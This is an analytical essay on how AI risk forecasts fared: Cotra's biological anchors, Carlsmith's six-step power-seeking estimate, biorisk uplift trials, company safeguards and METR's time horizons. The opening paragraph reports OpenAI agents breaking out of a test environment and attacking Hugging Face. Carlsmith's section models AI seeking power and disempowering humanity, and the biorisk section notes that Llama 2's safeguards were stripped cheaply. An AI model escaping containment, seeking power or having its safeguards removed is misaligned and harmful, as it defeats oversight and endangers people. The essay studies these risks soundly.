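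A good record of forecasting the speed of AI progress is not evidence for a high extinction estimate. Company leaders came closest in Todd's comparison, but they might be right about benchmarks and still greatly underestimate or overestimate the danger. To test beliefs about danger, forecasters would need questions about how AI systems behave and whether safeguards hold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. We would learn more about forecasters' judgement of the risk from the probabilities they had given such an event beforehand than from any number of forecasts about mathematics scores.

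## Estimates that their authors changed, disowned or withdrew

A survey median can double without anyone admitting a mistake, but a forecaster who publishes an estimate under her own name has to decide what to do with it when she stops believing it. She can publish a new estimate and explain the change, disown the old one without replacing it, or withdraw the document.

### Cotra's route from the brain to a date

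Ajeya Cotra built the Biological Anchors model while she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", one whose effect on the world would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the method was the biggest input to his view of AI timelines, apart from his trust in other people's judgement.

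Cotra measured computing in arithmetic operations, such as one addition or multiplication. Her central estimate was that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. She estimated that a transformative model would need ten times as many because the designs of 2020 seemed crude.

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Cotra estimated the computing needed for training by multiplying the model's operations per second by the seconds of experience in each data point and the number of data points. Larger models need more data points. The length of each data point depends on how long it takes to tell whether a change in the model's behaviour helped. This takes about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to master new skills. If each data point is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times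 more computing. Cotra thought any length from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

She therefore considered several possible requirements and gave each a weight. The weights below are hers, and the medians come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, which explains the model and which she gave feedback on.

| Training needs as much computing as... | Median, in operations | Weight |
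|---|---|---|
| a human brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| a brain-sized model learning from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³² | 20% |
| a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| a brain-sized model learning from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| a brain-sized model learning from months or years at a time | 10³⁷ | 15% |
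| all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| none of these, because the requirement is higher still | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra then estimated when developers could afford the training. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so a training run of 3 × 10³⁴ operations would have cost $300 quadrillion. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount of computing needed about as often. By 2050 each would have halved twelve times, cutting the cost by a factor of about 17 million, to roughly $18 billion. She also expected developers' budgets to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Over the whole range of computing requirements, the model gave a 50% chance that training would be affordable by 2052, which Cotra rounded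 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### The 2022 update

Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She also worked out how much evidence such a change implies. In odds, 15% is about 0.18 to 1 and 35% is about 0.54 to 1, so what she had learned since 2020 must have been about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

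One of her reasons was that her figure for how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low. With prices, algorithms and budgets all improving at the rates above, a tenfold error moves the date by only two or three years.

A more important reason for the ten-year shift in Cotra's forecast was that she was now forecasting a less capable AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because faster AI research would soon produce the rest. This also made it more plausible that short tasks would be enough to train the model, since a model can learn to write code without practising on projects that last months. Some readers still defend a median near 2050 for the event Cotra first defined, which required AI capable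 of raising world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%.

In comments on the update, readers also pointed out an oddity in the model. Other researchers had discovered in 2022 that developers could get better results from the same amount of computing by training smaller models on more data. In Cotra's model, this discovery pushed back the date of transformative AI. She had fixed the size of the transformative model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data and therefore more computing. One reader thought it perverse that a more efficient way to improve AI should count as a reason to expect it later, and said the model relied too heavily on the biological comparison.

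Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. She wrote that she faced "sluggish updating incentives", because a large revision would make people think less of her earlier reasoning. But most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early. When a reader pointed out that her new numbers gave a 10% chance by 2026 but only another 5% by 2030, she agreed that the first figure looked a bit high and added that such intuitions could change from day to day.

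Stein-Perlman (2022) promptly linked to the revision on 3 August in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and a reader immediately asked him to add "median" to the title so that nobody would think Cotra considered the world safe until 2040. The revision had little effect on spending. Cotra wrote that shorter timelines should in theory move money from other risks to AI, but that Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked the capacity to find and assess enough grants.

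### The parameter that mattered most

The largest fault in the 2020 forecast became clear only when others had several years of data to compare with it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had graded a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The difference matters a lot over the increases involved, because a trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

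Cotra's estimates were close on spending and the price of computing. Most of the error came from algorithms, which had improved about threefold a year, not the 1.3-fold she assumed. She had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition software, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She then slowed that rate because she thought progress on a narrow test would overstate progress on a transformative model. Without that adjustment, her estimate would still have been only about 1.7-fold a year.

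Cotra had told readers in 2020 that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on the other three main parts. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited the remark and warned that an elaborate model might depend on one or two guesses. A reader of her 2022 update asked whether she still assumed a doubling every two and a half years, when newer data suggested one year. The weakness was therefore publicly known, but nobody had yet measured how much it mattered.

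Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when the measured rates replace the assumed ones. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the method's favour, because correcting one or two inputs produces a forecast close to what many people now expect. But agreement with current opinion is weaker evidence than agreement with an outcome, and the predicted event hasn't happened. The exercise does show the value of publishing the workings, because Cotra's date was probably off by decades and readers could trace most of the error to one growth rate.

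### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, left his original estimate in place when he changed his mind. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimated the probability that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems that then permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith divided the event into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The two right-hand columns below show his final estimate if the probability of one step alone is ten percentage points lower or higher.

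| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Answer if 10 points lower | Answer if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems that plan and understand strategy become affordable to build | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
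| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Multiplying Carlsmith's numbers gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. No single change in the table moves the answer by much more than one percentage point. But using the lower number at every step gives 1.6%, and using the higher number at every step gives 12.7%, so two people who disagree only mildly at each step can differ by a factor of eight overall. Carlsmith tried wider ranges and got answers from about 1% to about 40%. He added that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

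Carlsmith's probabilities can be multiplied only because each one assumes that the earlier steps are true, and he warned that people are bad at estimating probabilities this way. Someone who has fully accepted that unsafe systems are tempting to deploy should worry more about every later step, but it is hard to reason from a premise one doesn't yet believe. Long chains also tend to give low estimates, because people are reluctant to put any step at 99%. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He conceded that this proved little, because by then he was used to thinking in the original six steps. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, since AI could disempower humanity even if some of the steps were false.

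In May 2022, about a year after he made the estimate public, Carlsmith added notes to the abstract, the introduction and the section on probabilities saying that his estimate was now above 10%. He left the original 5% and the reasoning behind it in the text. This is better than silently replacing the figure, but the notes omit the most useful information, which is new values for the six steps. Raising the third step from 40% to 80% would take the result past 10%, and so would adding eight percentage points to each of the first five. The first change would mean that Carlsmith had become much more pessimistic about the engineering, and the second that he had become slightly more pessimistic about nearly everything. A legislator deciding whether to pay for safety research or restrict deployment would want to know which change he had made.

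### Yudkowsky's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and now argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, once made some very confident forecasts. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), on his book with Nate Soares, quotes his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", which he made when he was about 20. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010.

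In a series of autobiographical essays in 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that much of his thinking in those years had been badly mistaken, above all his belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it. He didn't replace the old dates with new ones. In a 2021 essay attacking Cotra's method, he argued that naming particular years does more harm than good to people's thinking.

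Yudkowsky's old dates drew criticism in 2022, after he published an essay that treated human extinction from AI as close to certain. Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) that people new to the subject were giving such statements too much weight. He cited the nanotechnology claim, the plan to build human-level AI before 2010, and Yudkowsky's later confidence that AI would advance in a sudden, local leap that needed little computing. He judged Yudkowsky's record mixed at best and thought it showed a habit of stating dramatic conclusions too confidently. He still thought the arguments for AI risk deserved serious attention.

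Some who replied to Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident but disagreed about how to account for it. Garfinkel would give him less weight than cautious researchers with better calibration. One critic preferred to correct for the overconfidence and then give the corrected view substantial weight, because a cautious person who makes few novel claims has had few chances to be wrong. Another argued that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to examine, and that original thinkers can be valuable for this even when nobody should adopt their probabilities. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

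A date that Yudkowsky gave at 20 and has since repudiated is poor evidence about his arguments 23 years later. Garfinkel's case is stronger when it points to a pattern, since Yudkowsky once warned that nanotechnology would arrive and kill everyone by default, and he now warns of the same outcome from AI. But a list of misses leaves out the predictions that did better. Yudkowsky had argued against Cotra that transformative AI would probably come before the 2050s, because researchers would find a new approach if the existing one proved slow. Astral Codex Ten judges that he was basically right about the direction, although the existing approach turned out to be fast and the new one hasn't appeared.

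Forecasts can stay in circulation after their authors disown them. The Guardian's reviewer was still citing Yudkowsky's 2010 date fifteen years after it had passed. The reviewer also allowed that a person can be overconfident and repeatedly predict doom and still be right. Policymakers shouldn't treat Yudkowsky's near-certainty as a measured probability. They need to examine his reasons for expecting disaster separately, and his old dates are little evidence for or against those reasons.

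### A ransomware figure that MIT took down

Cotra and Carlsmith left their old numbers public, but researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management took down a figure about current attacks. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Michael Siegel and co-authors, covered more than 2,800 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. It attributed about 80% of the attacks recorded in 2024 to groups that used AI. Some of the co-authors worked for Safe Security, which sells tools for managing cyber risk.

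The figure would have been easy to misread even if the classification had been right. If a group used AI to write an email in one attack and did not use it in the next ten, a count by group would still treat all eleven attacks as "AI-driven". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont rejected the classification itself. He wrote in the autumn of 2025 that the paper labelled almost every major ransomware group as a user of AI without evidence, and that it included malware from before the current generation of AI tools. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, was equally scathing.

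MIT removed the paper soon after the criticism became public and posted a notice that the authors were updating it in response to recent reviews. By then the paper had been online for about half a year. Someone who had already put "80% of ransomware attacks" into a briefing would have had to go back to the source to discover the problem, and would have found neither a replacement figure nor any indication of how wrong the 80% might be.

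### A climate projection that central banks had used

In a case from climate policy, the journal, the critics and the authors all left a fuller record. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in Nature. From data on more than 1,600 regions, they projected that climate change would leave average incomes 19% lower within 26 years than they would otherwise have been, with a likely range of 11% to 29%. That November, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, built the work into its scenarios for testing how banks would cope with climate damage.

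In August 2025 three other economists, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, showed in the same journal that the results depended heavily on faulty economic data from Uzbekistan. When they left Uzbekistan out, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Christof Schötz separately argued that the original study had understated its uncertainty by treating data from neighbouring regions as more independent than they are.

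Kotz and his colleagues accepted that there were errors and retracted the paper in December 2025, about 20 months after publication. According to the retraction notice, the errors concerned Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999, and the changes were too large for an ordinary correction. A revised version, not yet peer-reviewed, puts the loss at 17%, with a range of 6% to 31%. The small change in the central figure reflects both the repaired data and new statistical controls for trends in the Uzbek figures. The wider range matters more to a supervisor, who now has to allow for a loss of about half the old lower bound.

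Nature keeps the retracted paper online and marks it as retracted, so later readers can compare the two versions. Correcting work that relied on the projection is harder. A bank that tested its loans against the network's scenarios in early 2025 used a damage estimate based on the faulty data. To correct the results, somebody at the bank has to know which paper the scenario used, notice the retraction and rerun the test.

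## Forecasts that AI would help make biological weapons

Outsiders can't rerun most forecasts of AI catastrophe the way economists could rerun the climate projection without Uzbekistan's data. The forecast that AI will help people make biological weapons is a partial exception, because researchers can give AI models to one group of people, withhold them from another and compare what the two groups manage to do. They call the difference uplift.

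### The Senate testimony of July 2023

The best-known version of this forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, said that some steps in using biology to cause harm required knowledge that people couldn't find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI models could already supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated to the models he expected in two to three years and saw a "substantial risk" that, without appropriate safeguards, they would "fill in all the missing pieces" and give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

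Amodei's forecast was about what AI would be able to do between July 2025 and July 2026, not whether anyone would attack. He never said how probable a "substantial risk" was, so nobody can give the forecast a Brier score. It is also conditional, and companies have since added safeguards, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence of whether he was right. The condition is easy to lose in retelling. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, for example, quotes a spoken version of the sentence without it.

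Part of Amodei's evidence was Anthropic's six-month study with biosecurity experts. He described its findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. The rest of his evidence was the growth in models' power, which he measured roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together these give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or from 32-fold in two years to 8,000-fold in three. But Amodei didn't say how much more power a model would need to supply the missing steps. The trend was good evidence that models would improve, but much weaker evidence about when they would be able to supply those steps.

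He asked Congress for tighter control over advanced chips and trained models, safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, and money for research on how to test. He did not ask for a pause, but he said that strict tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary.

### Openly released models and the missing comparison

Amodei also warned that attackers could avoid a company's safeguards by using an open model. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run and alter it privately. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues studied this risk with 17 volunteers in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023). Each volunteer posed as a terrorist and spent one to three hours asking two versions of Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain the virus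 behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The ordinary version almost always refused, but the other, whose safeguards outside developers had removed for about $200, nearly always tried to help. No volunteer gathered all the necessary information, though one came close.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, however good the original safeguards were. They proposed making developers liable for misuse that causes damage above a set threshold.

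The comparison shows that people can easily strip the safeguards from an open model. But no group tried the task with a search engine alone, so we can't tell whether the model gave the volunteers anything they couldn't have found by searching the web.

In *Propaganda or Science*, an essay from autumn 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn traced the evidence behind a policy paper on open models. 1a3orn proposed testing any claim that a model would help make biological weapons by checking whether it supplies information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and whether a lack of information is what stops attackers. Textbooks explain how atomic bombs work, for instance, but few people can get refined uranium. 1a3orn found no good evidence on either point in the papers cited. The strongest evidence came from Anthropic, which had called the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast"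 but hadn't published the data. Its experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning the models, and outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had spent as long searching the internet.

One of Gopal's co-authors replied that a search-only group would have made the study much more rigorous, and accepted that the results couldn't show that the open models of 2023 raised the risk. The co-author said the paper's real claim was about future models. That claim depends on a forecast of what later models can do, and an experiment with 17 people using Llama 2 provides little evidence about that.

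Others defended the secrecy, arguing that publishing biosecurity evidence would sometimes help an attacker, and that critics who see only the published part will underestimate the strength of the case. This is a fair point, but secrecy also means that a mistake in the unpublished part can go uncorrected for a long time. Somebody with the right clearance and no stake in the answer has to check the data, and a private briefing from the forecaster is not a substitute.

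Researchers soon began to include the missing comparison group, people with only the internet. In a study published in January 2024, OpenAI set written tasks for 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving them either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, those with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. At the end of that year, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) still described the research as at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness.

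### What a panel of experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the extinction tournament, then tried to quantify the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) summarises answers from 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, first as a baseline and then for a series of imagined situations.

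| Situation | Median expert's probability of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, designed it to test knowledge that virologists normally gain through practice. Most participants thought AI would not match the best of five expert teams until after 2030. SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's model o3 had done so by April 2025, three months before the study came out.

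The safeguards in the last row would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in that situation. That reduction doesn't apply to the 1.5%, which comes from a different question. Companies would keep the weights of leading models private and make it harder for users to trick the models into helping, while governments would require DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. A legislator therefore can't tell from the 0.4% how much of the benefit would come from regulating AI and how much from regulating DNA suppliers, whose checks attackers would face with or without AI.

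The second and third rows also seem hard to reconcile. A world in which half of untrained people can make influenza virus sounds much more dangerous than one in which a model does well on a written test, yet the experts gave the influenza scenario a slightly lower number. Both estimates could still be right, since a model as good as the best virologists might help trained attackers too. But they suggest that the experts agreed AI would raise the risk several-fold without having a settled view of which abilities would raise it.

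In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti, a co-author of the study, estimated how AI could change the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. He supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that it also helped significantly in planning an attack. He estimated that the annual probability of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That figure implies that the average epidemic would kill about two million people, so the estimate depends as much on the assumed severity as on the probability. Experimenters can measure the ten-point increase in a laboratory.

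### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

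The team's main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant finished the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

The other results tended to favor AI. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more participants completed the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half, though the model gave an 85.5% probability that it helped at least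 a little. The team decided on this analysis afterwards because the main comparison had produced so little information, so it deserves less weight than an analysis registered in advance.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. It would therefore probably have found "no significant difference" even if AI had a moderate effect.

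The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare their median forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Finishing with internet only | Finishing with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
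| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest out, although 17 people are too few to establish that as a rule.

The earlier panel had expected AI to match virologists on a test at least five years later than it did, while these forecasters expected AI to help novices far more than it did. An official who follows only the test scores will see that the panel underestimated the models, but not that these forecasters overestimated how much the models would help novices.

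When the forecasters learned the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 2025 panel had put the risk at 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. AI had done that months before Parry and colleagues began their survey, yet their forecasters started at 0.3%, even though their question covered a slightly broader kind of disaster. The two groups were different people, and some of the later forecasters may not have heard about the test. Still, the conditional forecast seems to have been a poor guide to what experts would believe when the condition came true.

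### Later models and trained attackers

This trial is not enough to judge Amodei's forecast wrong. The forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026, and the trial took place in the first weeks of that period. GPT-5 came out only two weeks before the trial ended. The results are direct evidence about the models available at the start of the period, but much weaker evidence about later ones.

Whether newer models would help novices more depends on why AI helped so little in the trial. If the obstacle was manual skill, better models might not change much. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits this explanation, since a video can show a technique that a chatbot can only describe. But Hong and colleagues also found that the models often recommended the wrong materials in the task where novices struggled most. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*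 (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and reports that the advice was frequently incorrect, and that models from 2026 are more accurate. This makes repeating the trial much more valuable, because newer models may have removed the obstacle of bad advice.

However, better advice is not yet evidence of better results in a laboratory, and researchers have not published a comparable trial with 2026 models. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster in Parry's survey expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to finish in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Both estimates were close to the result the forecasters had just seen, and such cautious forecasts have usually been too low for AI tests.

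The set-up also made the task easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But the novices had only eight weeks, while an attacker could take years. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a society shouldn't count on attackers' inexperience to protect it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

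The trial did not include trained people, who worry many biosecurity specialists more than novices do. Citing the Guardian, Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London as saying that AI amplifies the expertise such people already have. Anthropic tested its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview by having biologists with doctorates write plans. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but graders judged none of the plans fully workable. The effect was much larger than among the novices, though the task was entirely written.

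The actual misuse Anthropic has seen also involves trained people. In autumn 2026 it disclosed five cases in which users sought Claude's help with potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, all were researchers outside the United States, and Anthropic closed their accounts. The cases don't prove hostile intent, since legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics.

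Skill also does not automatically lead to attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If almost nobody with the ability to carry out an attack wants to, AI would have to give that ability to a great many more people before the risk rose much. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how many people would want to attack, which laboratory trials cannot measure.

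### What companies did in the meantime

Anthropic and OpenAI acted before the trial. Both had adopted if-then commitments, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain biological and similar weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. The protections included filters for dangerous questions and better security against theft of the model's weights.

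OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer. It classified the model as "High" in biological capability, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and called the classification precautionary. At the time, Active Site's novices had completed three of their eight weeks.

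The companies have since used stronger language. Transformer reports that OpenAI described GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of giving novices that kind of help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it justified Level 3 safeguards by the model's "demonstrated capabilities", whereas nine months earlier it had said only that it couldn't rule such capabilities out. Anthropic judged that the model didn't need Level 4 safeguards, which it had not yet defined, and conceded that it was "not sure" how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. Active Site's result, published the same month, is compatible with the companies' statements, because they were assessing newer models, mostly with written tests and exercises in which experts tried to extract dangerous help. But no published laboratory result supported the stronger wording.

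Governments have also acted, partly through measures that don't require knowing how much AI helps people make biological weapons. By November 2026 the United States had introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science report listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

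### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of evidence

When a company adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, it accepts the burden of showing that its model isn't dangerous, whereas usually others would have to show that it is.

Timing is the best argument for doing this, since companies face the same evidence dilemma as policymakers. Active Site's trial began in June 2025, and by the time its results came out the following February, every model in it had a successor. The possible losses are also lopsided. A company can remove a filter that turns out to be unnecessary. Without one, the expert panel's numbers imply that the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would cause at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, since each epidemic in the forecast kills more than 100,000 people. Even if the panel exaggerated tenfold, that would be at least 120. The argument is stronger still for open models,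 because a developer can't take back published weights.

No study can prove that an effect is completely absent, and a bad study rules out less than a good one. A trial with ten participants would leave almost every possibility open. If "cannot rule out" is the only standard for imposing restrictions, ignorance is enough to trigger them, and no amount of ordinary testing will lift them. That may be acceptable for a filter that imposes little burden. It becomes harder to accept as the burden grows, because the same standard could justify withholding a model from every biologist or stopping development altogether. Filters have drawbacks too. David Kainer, a computational biologist at the University of Queensland, points out in Lianhe Zaobao that harmful and ordinary research often use very similar methods, so tight restrictions can obstruct useful work.

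Citing precautionary classifications as evidence can lead to circular reasoning. A company classifies a model as "High" to be careful, a newspaper reports that the company considers the model dangerous, and a legislator cites the report as evidence of danger, though nobody has measured anything new. The classification is good evidence of what the company fears, and perhaps of what its unpublished tests show, but it shouldn't count as evidence independent of the forecast that prompted it.

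I think the standard is defensible if the company says in advance how large an effect it needs to exclude. As a starting point, Parry and colleagues' forecasters said they would put the risk of a large outbreak at 0.7% instead of 0.3% if a repeat of the trial found 25% of the AI group finishing against 5% of the internet group. Suppose a company had promised to keep its strictest safeguards until a trial excluded a fivefold effect of this kind. Hong and colleagues' result would have met that condition for novices using mid-2025 models, since the upper end of their interval for the core tasks is 2.35. The company would still have to repeat the trial for its 2026 models and run a different one for people with laboratory experience.

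## METR's time horizon trend and its corrections

Active Site took eight weeks to measure how much the models available one summer could help novices, whereas METR can test a new model on its software tasks in a few weeks. METR has tested enough models to plot a trend that begins in 2019. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the International AI Safety Report relies on this chart. AI Futures Project also used the trend when it wrote AI 2027.

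### How METR makes the measurement

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. The longest take up to 30 hours. A typical eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can score all 170 tasks.

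METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and records how long they take. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For 21 of the original tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to each model's results:

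*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the length of the task. METR chooses *h* and β so that the curve best fits the model's record. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and β is 1. The model should then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

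METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

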